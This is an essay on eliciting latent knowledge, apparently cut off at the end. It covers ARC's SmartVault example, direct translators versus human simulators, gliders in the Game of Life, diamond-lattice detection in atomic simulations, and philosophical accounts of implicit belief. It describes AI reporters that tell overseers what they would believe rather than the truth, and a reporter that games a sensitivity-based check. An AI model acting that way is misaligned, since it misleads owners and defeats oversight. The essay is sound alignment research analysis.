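# Whether a fine-grained simulation knows the high-level facts it implies

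## The question and the example that raises it

A fine-grained simulation predicts what a system will do by dividing it into many small parts, such as atoms or the cells of a grid, and updating each part by a local rule. The state of such a simulation is a long list of small facts. People mostly want to know high-level facts, which concern objects, events or institutions, such as whether a diamond is still in a room or whether somebody stole it. A simulation can get every small fact right without having a variable for "diamond" or "theft". The question is whether such a simulation knows that the diamond is gone when the small facts imply it.

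*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the question a practical form. It was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. The paper uses "latent knowledge" to mean what a model infers about a situation in order to predict it but does not show in the prediction.

### The diamond in the vault

The example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them instead. The core of the system is the predictor, a model that has learned to take the camera's record so far and a possible sequence of actions, and produce a video of what the camera would show next. People judge whether such videos look good, and another model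 learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches for a sequence of actions whose video this second model predicts people would judge to be good.

Some plans will make the diamond look safe on camera when it is not. A complicated sequence of actions might let a thief leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, or might corrupt the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after it is gone. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them, but do not want to depend on them, because a capable enough search may find plans that fool every sensor at once.

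They are hopeful because the predictor forecast the video correctly. It seems that a model that predicts what a corrupted camera will show must have taken the corruption into account at some point. So they propose adding a second system, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. People would train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answers, hoping that it will still answer honestly about cases they cannot follow.

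Two very different reporters would pass that training. To describe them exactly, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables, or nodes, with arrows showing which ones depend on which. Given some observations, one can use the net to calculate how probable each value of each node is. The human's net has a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net has no such node, but it has one for every position (*x*, *y*, *z*), whose value is whatever is there. A function can still translate the predictor's values into the human's by searching the positions for the diamond and finding which of the human's values covers that place. A reporter that answers by applying the correct translation is called a direct translator.

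The other reporter is a human simulator. It uses only the nodes for the actions and the video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. When a thief takes the diamond in full view of the camera, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the thief first puts a picture in front of the lens, the direct translator still answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe. The training data contain only cases that people could judge, so nothing in them favours the direct translator. Any mistake by the labellers favours the human simulator, which copies it.

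The predictor in this illustration has an ontology mismatch with its users because the variables it predicts with are not the concepts they think in. Christiano and colleagues describe several sorts of mismatch. For example, an AI might model the world as atoms where people think in rigid bodies, or it might forecast the course of a society from principles about how ideas spread that never mention what any individual believes. They assume that a correct translation exists in the cases they study, but concede in a footnote that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why anyone should expect them to exist.

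Using one node per position creates a fairly mild mismatch. A node can still take the value "diamond", so this predictor has the concept and lacks only a variable for the diamond's location. A predictor that tracked carbon atoms would lack both. That case is harder, so it helps to examine it in a world much simpler than a vault.

### A world made of cells

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a grid of square cells, each of them live or dead. Time goes in steps. At every step each cell takes a new state, which depends on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are live:

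- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live;
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live;
- every other cell is dead at the next step.

This world's only laws determine a cell's new state from its present state *s* (1 for live, 0 for dead) and the number *n* of its live neighbours. The new state is 1 when *n* = 3, or when *s* = 1 and *n* = 2, and 0 otherwise.

Among the patterns that turn up in it is the glider. Here is one over four steps, with # for a live cell and a dot for a dead one:

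```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

One can check this by hand. At step 0 the leftmost cell of the second row is dead and has three live neighbours, so it is live at step 1. The cell below it is live but has only one live neighbour, so it dies. By step 4 the original shape has reappeared one cell down and one cell to the right, and on an otherwise empty grid it will repeat this forever. Only one of the five cells that were live at the start is live at step 4. *The Existence of Software* points out that the cells stay where they are and that the thing that moves is a higher-level object.

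To predict this world exactly, a program needs only the grid and the rule. The rule fits in a table of eighteen entries, one for each combination of a cell's state (live or dead) and its number of live neighbours (zero to eight). With these, the program can follow a lone glider for a million steps and correctly place it 250,000 cells down and across from where it started. The program has no list of gliders and no variable for a glider's position or direction.

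The table has no entry specific to the glider. A glider fits into a three-by-three square, and each update looks at exactly such a square, but the update uses only the number of live neighbours, not their arrangement. The dead cell in the middle of the glider at step 0 has five live neighbours. Five live cells can lie around a dead one in 56 ways, eight of which have the shape of a glider, and the table has one entry for all 56. No part of the program behaves differently because a glider is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* makes a corresponding point about the world itself, that no cell depends directly on what happens at the large scale and that the "zoology" of gliders and other creatures is in an important sense in the eye of the beholder.

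One could go further and deny that gliders exist. Runestone Academy's *Realism*, part of a textbook, considers the argument that a Life world consists of cells and that a glider does not even keep the same ones. It then questions this argument, because hurricanes and people do not keep the same parts either. Steinhart's *Ontology in the Game of Life*, by contrast, uses set theory to construct the glider from cells, which gives an exact sense to the claim that it exists on a higher level. The question about knowledge does not require settling whether gliders exist. Given a grid and a description of the five-cell pattern, "there is a glider at this place at this step" is either true or false, and the program has no variable that stores the answer.

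Christiano and colleagues work out their own Life example, which has people in it. These people cannot see single cells, only the number of live cells in each block a thousand cells wide and a thousand high. From these counts they infer objects, which they sort into five kinds, plus two vague classes, "active" and "stable", for everything that confuses them. The kind they call D is the glider, which has five cells and moves diagonally. They would predict that a D at (4, 10) at step 30 will be at (5, 11) at step 34. The predictor for this world also receives only the counts, so it assigns probabilities to complete histories of the cells, and it has no entry for D. If it received the whole starting grid instead, it would no longer be uncertain, but it would still describe the world in cells while the people describe it in objects.

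A mismatch is also harder to deal with in Life because an eighteen-entry table can drive a grid of any size. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, lists among the difficult cases a predictor that is very short to describe but enormous when it runs, such as a vast simulation based on simple physical laws, and Life is a very clear example.

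Christiano and colleagues value the picture of an AI that thinks in atoms as a source of clear, simplified examples, not as a forecast of what trained models will look like inside. They do not think such a deep physical mismatch is very likely. If it did occur, they say, it might be one of the easier cases, because scientists are good at working out how a new structure plays the same role as an old one, and the correct translation would probably stand out from its rivals. They worry far more about messy mismatches, in which a model's internal variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human concepts and may not look like concepts at all. The examples of cells and atoms are useful because the predictor's workings are fully known, so a disagreement about whether the Life program knows of the glider cannot be a disagreement about how the program works.

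### Explicitly, implicitly or not at all

The first of three things one might say about a predictor is that it knows a high-level fact explicitly, in a variable or feature that stands for the fact and that one can read directly. A Life program that kept a register of gliders, with a position and direction for each, would know about them in this way. The plain program would not, which is hard to dispute because one can read all of its code and find no register.

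The program may still know the fact implicitly. The live and dead cells in its memory determine whether there is a glider at (4, 10), even though no variable stores that fact. Similarly, a full list of the pieces on a chessboard determines whether White has two bishops, without a separate entry for that fact.

Alternatively, the predictor may not know the fact at all. On this view, it knows about cells, and the knowledge about gliders belongs to whoever supplies a description of the pattern and compares it with the grid. A translation would then add something the predictor never had, and attributing latent knowledge of gliders to the predictor would credit it with the translator's work.

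Whether the predictor knows about the diamond affects what the reporter must tell the diamond's owner. Christiano and colleagues require that a reporter not give an answer that the predictor unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another one. Suppose that a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake and that the predictor tracked every atom of the exchange. The owner asks whether the diamond is still there, and the reporter replies that it cannot tell. If the predictor knew, explicitly or implicitly, that the diamond was gone, the reporter has withheld what the owner needed and broken the requirement. If the predictor knew nothing about diamonds, the reporter has passed on everything the predictor knew and met the requirement, even though the owner doesn't learn of the theft.

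Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as fundamental fields in constant change, and a person who asks it whether this is the chair he was sitting on a minute ago. They hold that the AI should say yes even if it has no single object that corresponds to the chair, because in the human's picture, its being the same chair explains why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05. If somebody had removed the chair in between and replaced it with a carefully chosen double, it would be unambiguously wrong to say that the same chair had been there all along.

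That is a judgment about what the AI should say, and it doesn't explain why the AI counts as knowing it. The authors give informal criteria for knowledge instead of a definition, and leave the final decision to human judgment. This is reasonable for their purposes, because they are looking for failures so plain that nobody would doubt the model knew better, and they would count it as real progress if the only failures left were debatable ones. But whether a simulation that contains only cells or atoms knows a high-level fact is debatable from the start.

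## What a reporter would have to compute

The Game of Life is simple enough that Christiano and colleagues could write out the translation as a program in an appendix. Their predictor receives only the counts of live cells in blocks of a million. It starts with a collection of possible histories of the grid, each with a probability. When counts come in, it discards every history that would have produced different counts and scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to one. To predict the next counts, it draws one of the remaining histories at random, weighted by probability, and reads the counts off it.

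The reporter receives these remaining histories and a question. For simplicity, every question has the same form: how probable is it that a certain place contains a certain object at a certain time? The direct translator, which the appendix calls the intended translator, answers as follows:

1. It looks up the pattern of cells that corresponds to the object.
2. It takes one of the histories and turns to the grid at the time in question.
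3. It compares the grid with the pattern, cell by cell, at the place in question.
4. If they match, it adds the probability of that history to its answer. It then goes on to the next history.

The human simulator goes through the same histories but never looks for the pattern. For each history, it works out the counts that people would see and reasons from them as people would. People reason much as the predictor does, except that their histories contain objects instead of cells. They know, for example, that an active region emits a D (the glider) on 2% of steps and an E, a 13-cell object that moves in a straight line along the grid, on 0.1% of steps. They discard the object histories that don't fit the counts, then work out what fraction of the remaining probability belongs to histories with the object at the place in question. The human simulator multiplies that fraction by the probability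 of the cell history it started from and adds up the results over all the cell histories.

Suppose that three cell histories remain, and that somebody asks whether there is a D at a certain place at step 30. The numbers here are invented:

| History | Probability | Is the glider's pattern there? | Probability of a D that people would infer from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0.9 |
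| 2 | 0.3 | no, but the counts look the same | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | no | 0.1 |

The direct translator outputs 0.5, and the human simulator outputs 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Most of the difference comes from history 2, in which something other than a glider produces a glider's counts.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week's work with Christiano, gives an earlier version of the example. Each pixel that people see covers ten million by ten million cells, because about ten million atoms fit side by side in a millimetre. The whole image covers 10²⁰ cells, and people see a new frame every hundred million steps. They protect something valuable with thick walls of still cells. An adversary then turns part of a wall into "soup", a region of constantly changing cells that regulates itself to keep its cell count the same. People who see only the counts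 think the wall is intact, so a human simulator answers that it is. A direct translator answers from the cells themselves and reports that the wall has become soup.

Nobody could run either reporter as written. Even five live cells in a single block could be arranged in about 8 × 10²⁷ ways, and the predictor would have to keep a separate history for each arrangement that fitted the counts. The code is there to state exactly what each reporter does. Both go through the same histories, so which one takes less computation depends only on how much work each does per history.

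### Why it can be cheaper to imitate a person

A reporter's length and running time matter because training can favour reporters that are shorter or faster. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising both, since at first sight either penalty should favour the direct translator. A human simulator has to contain everything people know about how the world works, even to answer one question, while a direct translator needs only definitions of the things people ask about.

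The human simulator's size depends only on how much people know, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, but the translator's size has no obvious limit.

The Life example assumes that reading counts off a grid and checking whether a pattern is present both take very little code. The comparison is then mainly between the length of the translator's stored patterns and the length of the human simulator's model of how objects behave. Suppose the objects people care about are larger and larger spaceships, which are patterns that travel across the grid. The translator must store the whole pattern, so a ship with twice as many cells takes up twice as much room. People's knowledge of the ship grows more slowly. The sentence "It moves in a straight line at speed 2" is the same length for a ship of 13 cells as for one of 13 million. For large enough ships, the translator could therefore become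 longer than the human simulator.

They make a similar argument about running time. To check one place, the translator has to compare every cell of the pattern, so its running time also grows in proportion to the pattern's size. They assume that if objects were larger, people would also see the world in larger blocks, so the work of fitting objects to the counts would grow more slowly than the number of cells.

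Outside Life, Christiano and colleagues describe the same growth in terms of layers of abstraction. In their example, a reporter has to report how many people are in a room, using a predictor that models low-level physics. If the predictor works with rigid bodies, the translator needs a function from rigid bodies to people. If it works with molecules, the translator must also get from molecules to rigid bodies, and atoms and fields would add further layers. They admit that this example isn't particularly realistic and that the layers could not continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They also imagine a predictor with 10¹³ nodes. Almost any question might require the translator to visit a large number of them, which takes a lot of computation even if it does very little at each one.

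*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* gives a different reason to expect imitation, one that does not depend on the size of the objects. A system that learns to answer people's questions has to learn how the world works in order to predict it, and how people think the world works in order to understand their questions. Once it has learned both, it can get from one to the other through the observations with very little extra machinery, whereas it would have to learn the correct translation separately.

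The argument about length seems weaker the more regular the objects are. Describing a million-cell pattern that repeats one small tile takes little more space than describing the tile. Christiano and colleagues claim only that human objects could be large enough for imitation to be simpler, which is most plausible for large objects with no short description.

They are more hopeful about penalizing running time. The predictor has already done the hard work of inferring what happened, and the translator may be able to reuse it. The human simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the video, which can be very difficult. A time penalty might therefore favour the translator if the training questions were difficult enough. They leave this open for further research.

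A human simulator that is simple and fast can also defeat other safeguards. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's state changes, since a plain human simulator responds only to the predicted video. But a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's state without conveying what the state implies about the room. If imitating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state, then so is this strategy.

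### Counting the work for a glider

These arguments compare how costs grow. For a small object, one can simply count.

A glider can travel in four directions and cycles through four forms as it moves, so the translator has to recognize 16 forms. The appendix's code looks up only one pattern for each object. Each form also needs a border of dead cells around its three-by-three square, because otherwise five cells that are part of something larger would count as a glider. With the border, each form is five cells by five, or 25 cells.

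| Task | Cells read or compared |
|---|---|
| Check one place for one form | 25 |
| Check one place for all 16 forms | 400 |
| Check every place on a 1000 by 1000 grid for all 16 forms, without shortcuts | about 400 million |
| Run the simulation for one step on the same grid | about 9 million |

Each step of the simulation takes 9 million reads, because updating each of the million cells requires reading its own state and those of its eight neighbours. A million steps take about 9 trillion reads. Checking afterwards whether the glider has arrived where it should takes only 25 more, if one already knows where to look and which form to expect.

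The most laborious search of the whole grid for gliders takes as much computation as 44 steps of simulation, but a lookup table makes the search much quicker. The nine cells of a three-by-three square can be live or dead in 512 combinations, and exactly 16 of these are gliders. A program can look up each square in a table of 512 entries and check the border only when it finds one of the 16. This takes about 9 million reads, plus a few more for the borders, so a complete register of gliders would roughly double the computation needed to run the simulation. The simulation already reads the same squares to update the cells, but its rule doesn't use the arrangement of live and dead cells, which the register would need.

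For an object this small, translation also takes less computation than imitation. The grid is 1000 by 1000, the size of one block in the appendix, and people see each block as a single number. Producing that number requires reading a million cells, and the human simulator must then reason about what it means. The predictor may already have counted the cells for its own forecast, but even then, checking for a glider at a given place would take only 400 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' argument applies to far larger objects.

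### Finding a diamond among atoms

A one-carat diamond weighs 0.2 grams and contains about 10²² carbon atoms. A simulation of those atoms would typically store the element and position of each one, but have no entry for the diamond.

Materials scientists already have a method for finding the diamond lattice in such a simulation, because silicon and germanium crystals have the same atomic arrangement as diamond. In *Global transition path search for dislocation formation in Ge on Si(001)*, Maras, Trushin and colleagues (2016) simulated a film of germanium on silicon with 80,000 atoms. To see how line defects form in the film, they identified every atom in a perfect diamond lattice and displayed only the others.

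They adapted common neighbour analysis, which classifies pairs of atoms by the neighbours they share. For each pair, it records the number of common neighbours, the number of bonds between those neighbours, and the number of bonds in the longest continuous chain of those bonds. Two atoms count as bonded if they are closer together than some cutoff distance. In the face-centred cubic lattice, which is how atoms pack in copper and gold, every atom has 12 nearest neighbours, and its pairing with each of them gives the numbers 4, 2 and 1.

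Each atom in diamond has only four nearest neighbours and has no nearest neighbours in common with any of them, so counting shared neighbours doesn't help identify the structure. A larger cutoff would include the second-nearest atoms, but the third-nearest are only about 17% farther away than those, so a little heat or strain is enough to make the two groups hard to tell apart.

Maras and colleagues solve this by using the fact that a diamond lattice consists of two face-centred cubic lattices, one threaded through the other. Their test for a single atom goes like this:

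1. Find its four nearest neighbours.
2. Find the nearest neighbours of each of those four, leaving out the original atom. In diamond there are three for each, which makes 12 second neighbours.
3. Take the average distance from the original atom to these 12, and multiply it by (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21, to get the cutoff for a bond.
4. Apply common neighbour analysis to the original atom and the 12 second neighbours, ignoring the four nearest.
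5. If all 12 pairs give 4, 2 and 1, mark the original atom as cubic diamond, which is the ordinary kind. If the 12 atoms have the arrangement of a hexagonal close-packed lattice instead, mark it as hexagonal diamond, a different stacking of the same atoms.

The 12 second neighbours belong to the same face-centred cubic lattice as the original atom. The next atoms in that lattice are 41% farther away, and the cutoff is halfway between the two distances, so small displacements don't change the result.

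OVITO, a program for displaying and analysing particle simulations, includes the test. *Local structure characterization in particle systems* (2026), an overview of such tools, highlights OVITO as one of four packages that researchers use to analyse simulation output. OVITO does part of a reporter's job by labelling each atom that a simulation has already placed.

The label is not enough to establish that there is a diamond in the room. The test checks only how the atoms are arranged, so a silicon chip would pass. If the simulation stores each atom's element, checking that too is an easy fix, but other gaps take more work.

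Atoms at the surface fail the test because some of their neighbours are missing. OVITO's *Identify diamond structure* describes extra labels for atoms on lattice sites next to, or one atom away from, an atom that passed. Atoms that fit no category get the label "Other". Researchers still use these labels, for example in *Atomistic study of dislocation formation during Ge epitaxy on Si* (2025). In a one-carat stone, fewer than one atom in a million is close enough to the surface to fail for this reason. The extra labels therefore barely change how much diamond the reporter finds, but they help it locate the stone's surface exactly.

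Heat is a bigger problem because it keeps every atom moving around its place in the lattice. Maras and colleagues designed their test to tolerate small displacements. *A probabilistic framework for crystal structure denoising, phase classification, and order parameters* (Kwon, Sadigh and colleagues, 2025) reports that hand-designed methods often give ambiguous or wrong labels under strong heat, in crystals with defects, or where different structures exist side by side. One alternative is to fit each atom's surroundings to a set of ideal templates, which OVITO's *Polyhedral template matching* describes as more reliable under strong heat.

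Kwon and colleagues trained a neural network that scores how well each atom fits each structure on a list. The network also moves the atoms step by step towards their ideal positions, which removes much of the effect of heat. In a test on 403 types of structure, it labelled more than 99.9% correctly when the atoms were in their ideal positions. It did about as well when the atoms were randomly displaced, typically by 0.15 ångström, roughly a tenth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. The network had trained on these types of structure, so the test is weaker evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

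Even with perfect labels, the reporter would have labels only for individual atoms, and the owner asked about an object. It could join each diamond atom to its diamond neighbours and treat every connected set as one piece, with a size and a location. A ring with three stones would then contain three pieces, and a grinding wheel covered in diamond dust would contain an enormous number. Somebody has to decide how large a piece must be to count as "a diamond".

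The reporter also has to follow the piece through time. If the thief leaves a glass copy, the labels on the pedestal change and the reporter can detect the swap at once. But if he leaves another real diamond of the same size and cut, no test of the lattice at a single moment will reveal the exchange. Simulations of atoms usually number them, so the reporter could check whether the piece on the pedestal still has the same atoms. It would need a rule for how many the stone may lose, since a scratch removes some and recutting may remove many. This check would not work for a glider, which the reporter would have to follow by its pattern. To tell whether the removal of the diamond was a theft, the reporter would also need information about ownership and consent.

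The test for labelling an atom requires roughly a hundred distances, including the 66 between pairs of its 12 second neighbours. The whole stone requires about 10²⁴ distances. A computer that calculated 10¹⁸ distances per second would need about twelve days.

Labelling the whole stone takes far more work than looking at a video, and a human simulator's work would not increase with the number of atoms. But it takes far less work than running the simulation. Simulations of this kind usually advance about a femtosecond per step, so one second in the vault would take about 10¹⁵ steps, each of which has to update every atom in the stone. Labelling the whole stone once per simulated second would add a negligible amount of computation.

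The diamond therefore supports Christiano and colleagues' argument about running time better than their argument about length. Labeling every atom takes longer for a larger stone, but the same short program works for any size. Because the lattice is the same throughout, the translator could even avoid most of that time by checking a few thousand random atoms, which would be enough to distinguish a diamond from a glass copy. A translator that had to recognize a watch would need a longer description and could not rely on such a small sample, because a watch has no lattice that repeats throughout.

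### The definition of the pattern

In the appendix's code, the function `convert_pattern` has a comment explaining that it returns the pattern of cells for an object, but no instructions. The predictor supplies the histories and their probabilities, and the rest of the translator would work just as well for any other pattern. Christiano and colleagues therefore leave out the only part of the program that would be specific to gliders. They can do so because their readers know, or can look up, what a glider looks like.

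The missing part could be very small. Listing the live cells in a three-by-three square specifies one form of the glider. Turning the square and running the simulation for a few steps gives all the other forms, so the simulation helps to complete the definition. But it would run equally well from any of the other 511 arrangements of the square's nine cells, so somebody has to choose which one to call a glider. People also have to decide which cell counts as the glider's position, and whether five cells still count as a glider when they are about to hit something.

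Methods for identifying crystals also need a definition. Lazar and Rycroft (2026), in *Structural identification in general crystalline systems via Voronoi cell topology*, explain that the usual methods recognize only a small, fixed set of structures. These methods label the atoms of any other crystal either as "other" or as the nearest structure in the set. Lazar and Rycroft's own method can handle crystals in general, but somebody first has to give it the ideal positions of the atoms in the crystal. It then considers the region of space that is closer to a given atom than to any other, works out every form this region can take when the atoms move slightly, and looks for those forms in the simulation.

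Maras and colleagues could write their test because they already knew how the atoms in a diamond are arranged. Kwon and colleagues' network learned from labeled examples. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explores how to find a pattern that nobody has defined, but the translator in the appendix can't answer questions about gliders until somebody fills in `convert_pattern`.

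## The view that the simulation already knows, because it leaves no alternative open

The definition of a glider missing from `convert_pattern` contains no information about any particular grid. The program already has all the information about the grid needed to determine whether there is a glider at (4, 10). If a reporter finds one there, all its information about this grid came from the predictor. On one influential view of belief, the predictor therefore knew about the glider all along.

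### Belief as the exclusion of possibilities

Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) describes a person's beliefs by the set of possible worlds they leave open, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. Believing that it is raining means being in a state that leaves open no world without rain, and learning something means ruling out worlds that were open before. Stalnaker calls his approach "pragmatic" rather than "linguistic". On this view, a belief helps to explain what somebody does, and it need not contain anything like a sentence. A dog can believe that its owner is at the back door without having a word for doors.

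A five-by-five patch of cells in the Game of Life has 2²⁵ possible arrangements of live and dead cells, about 33.6 million, and 16 of these have a lone glider in the middle. Someone who knows only that five of the cells are live can narrow the possibilities to 53,130 arrangements, but these still include the 16 with gliders, so this person does not know whether there is a glider. The state of a program running Life leaves only one arrangement open. If that arrangement has a glider, no world without a glider is left open, so "there is a glider here" is part of the content of the program's state. Likewise, the content of a vault simulation's state includes "the diamond is there" if every world with atoms in the simulated positions contains the diamond. The same assumption is less safe for facts like theft.

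The direct translator in Christiano and colleagues' appendix nearly implements this account as a program, treating each history of the grid as a possible world. In the example with three histories, it answered 0.5 because the predictor still allowed both worlds where the answer is 1 and worlds where it is 0. When only one history remains, the answer must be 0 or 1.

The view also treats equivalent programs alike. Suppose a second Life program keeps a register of each glider's form and position, and uses an ordinary grid only for cells outside the gliders. This program never stores the fact that a glider's lower right cell is live, but it can compute that from the register. Few people would say it doesn't know about that cell. It is then hard to say that the original program doesn't know about the glider, since the two programs leave open exactly the same worlds and a short calculation converts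 either one's variables into the other's. Anyone who holds that a program knows only what its variables store has to say that the two programs know different things, although they always make the same predictions.

This matters when a predictor's ontology doesn't match its users'. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo (2019) describe information as a "common currency" among creatures whose minds work in radically different ways. Their example is a cantina full of drinkers from many alien species. One can say that two of them have the same piece of information without finding any component they have in common.

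### Patterns that come with the dots

David Lewis uses a dot-matrix picture to illustrate how high-level facts relate to low-level ones in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physicalism. The picture can be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or no dot at each point. "The global properties are nothing but patterns in the dots", he writes. Two pictures cannot differ in symmetry without differing somewhere in their dots, so placing every dot also settles whether the picture is symmetrical. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, and say that the symmetry supervenes on the dots.

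Lewis's claim is about what the picture contains. A printer has every dot of the picture in its memory, yet it sounds odd to say that the printer knows the picture is symmetrical. But it sounds just as odd to say that the printer knows where the dots are. If it did know that, then on Stalnaker's account it would also know that the picture is symmetrical, because the picture is symmetrical in every possible world with those dots. Without an account like Stalnaker's, Lewis's picture shows that the glider is nothing more than the cells, but not that anyone who knows the facts about the cells also knows the facts about the glider.

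Research on diagrams comes closer to the point, because people use diagrams to store and extract information. In *Surrogate reasoning*, Jon Barwise and Atsushi Shimojima (1995) studied reasoning that people partly hand over to aids such as diagrams, models and computers. They introduced the term "free ride" for cases where drawing some facts automatically draws others. Suppose somebody draws a circle for diamonds inside a circle for crystals, and a circle for glass entirely outside the one for crystals. The circle for diamonds is then also outside the circle for glass, so the diagram expresses the fact that no diamond is made of glass, even though nobody took a separate step to infer it.

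The glider resembles another of Shimojima's examples even more closely. *Sketching Formal Semantics of Graphical Meaning Derivation* describes a diagram that shows the result of a race among five runners as a row of names. Its only convention is that the runner whose name is *n*th from the left finished *n*th. A reader can also see that Ken finished after Jon, because his name is further to the right, or count how many people finished between Jon and Ron, although the convention mentions neither "after" nor "between". Shimojima calls these meanings derivative and insists that they are not arbitrary creations of the reader. They follow from the convention together with the way order works in both rows of names and races. If the convention ran from right to left instead, a name further to the right would mean an earlier finish.

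The Life program also has one basic convention, that a 1 in memory stands for a live cell at the matching place. By Shimojima's reasoning, a glider's pattern of ones and zeros then means that there is a glider, whether or not anybody has said so. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the glider exists only for someone looking at the grid.

A program can hold a glider in memory without having detected it. A person looking at a diagram picks out shapes by eye, and Shimojima, in *Semantic Properties of Diagrams and Their Cognitive Potentials* (2015), discusses who does the inference in a free ride and whether the ride is really free. A program that stores a grid a thousand cells wide row by row would keep a glider from the top left corner in memory positions 1, 1002, 2000, 2001 and 2002, counting from zero. Those positions contain the pattern, but something has to read them together to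 find the shape. Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon argued in a 1987 paper, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001), that how quickly a reader can extract a fact from a diagram is separate from whether the diagram contains it.

Shimojima's *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off* examines why formats that make inference easy, such as diagrams, tend to be inflexible in what they can express. A single grid cannot express that a glider is in one of two places, since every cell has to be either live or dead. That is why Christiano and colleagues' predictor, which receives only counts, needs a separate history for every possibility. So a program with one grid leaves no alternative open simply because its format cannot represent alternatives. If its starting grid was a guess, it has ruled out nearly every world without grounds. On this view,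 the grid's content must therefore count as knowledge only if the grid is right, and for a good reason.

### Levesque's two kinds of belief

The computer scientist Hector Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, gave the usual distinction a formal treatment. An agent explicitly believes what it actively holds to be true, and implicitly believes whatever follows from that. Everything it believes explicitly, it also believes implicitly. For the plain Life program, with a lone glider on its grid, the two kinds of belief would contain the following:

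| Statement | Explicit? | Implicit? |
|---|---|---|
| A certain cell is live | yes | yes |
| Exactly five cells are live | no | yes |
| There is a glider at this place | no | yes |
| A million steps from now, the glider will be 250,000 cells down and across | no | yes, given the rule |
| 2,027 is a prime number | no | yes |

The third row is what the view needs. The last two rows come with it, and they are where the trouble starts.

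Levesque's logic complicates the third row. To define explicit belief, he replaces possible worlds with situations, in which a statement can be true, false, neither or both. As a result, an agent can explicitly believe *p* and "if *p* then *q*" without explicitly believing *q*. But an agent that explicitly believes two statements also explicitly believes them joined by "and". So if "there is a glider here" is just shorthand for 25 statements about single cells joined by "and", the program would explicitly believe it. If "glider" is instead its own term, linked to the pattern by a separate statement, the program believes there is a glider only implicitly, and only if it also holds the linking statement or that statement is true in every possible world.

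So the classification depends on whether a definition counts as information. On Stalnaker's account, an agent knows definitions automatically, because they exclude no possible worlds. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern extended Levesque's work by requiring that an agent be aware of a concept before it can have explicit beliefs about it. By that standard, a simulation with no concept of a diamond could only implicitly believe that the diamond is gone.

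### Knowing every theorem

In standard epistemic logic, which began with Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Logic*). Suppose an agent knows *p*, and *q* is true in every world where *p* is true. Then *q* is true in every world the agent considers possible, so the agent knows *q*. On this definition, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows everything that follows from them. Since a mathematical truth holds in every possible world, even somebody who has never heard of the axioms counts as knowing all the theorems. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

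Rohit Parikh connects this view to Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates leads a slave boy to a geometrical result by asking questions and concludes that the boy already knew it. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, Parikh points out that deduction would then seem dispensable, yet Socrates had to lead the boy through deductions to reach the result.

The Life program raises the same problem. The starting grid and the rule determine the grid at step one million. If the program leaves open no world that breaks the rule, it already knows that later grid before it has updated a single cell. Yet anyone who wanted to see the later grid would still run the program. Stalnaker himself wrote in 1991 that computation makes no sense as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent.

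One can avoid the absurdity by claiming less. Hintikka considered, but did not favour, reading his logic as describing what follows from an agent's knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Levesque defines implicit belief this way, as what follows from an agent's beliefs. Omniscience is then harmless, because nobody expects an agent to have worked out everything its beliefs imply. But "the simulation implicitly knows that the diamond is gone" then means only that this follows from the positions of the atoms, which everyone in the dispute already accepts, including those who say that the simulation does not know about the diamond at all.

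### Stalnaker's replies

Stalnaker wants to keep the stronger claim. One of his replies is that somebody who seems not to know a theorem may really not know that a certain sentence expresses a truth. That is a fact about words, and it varies between possible worlds, so one can fail to know it. This fits the diamond case fairly well, since the simulation would know that the diamond is gone but not that the English word "diamond" applies to this arrangement of carbon, and the reporter would supply the word. The problem is that the reply applies equally well to everything else. The Life program has no sentences, so there would be no mathematical truth it failed to know.

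His better-known reply is that people have divided belief states. A person can be in two stable belief states at once, each leaving open its own set of possible worlds and guiding action in different circumstances. A consequence that follows only from the two together need not be part of either.

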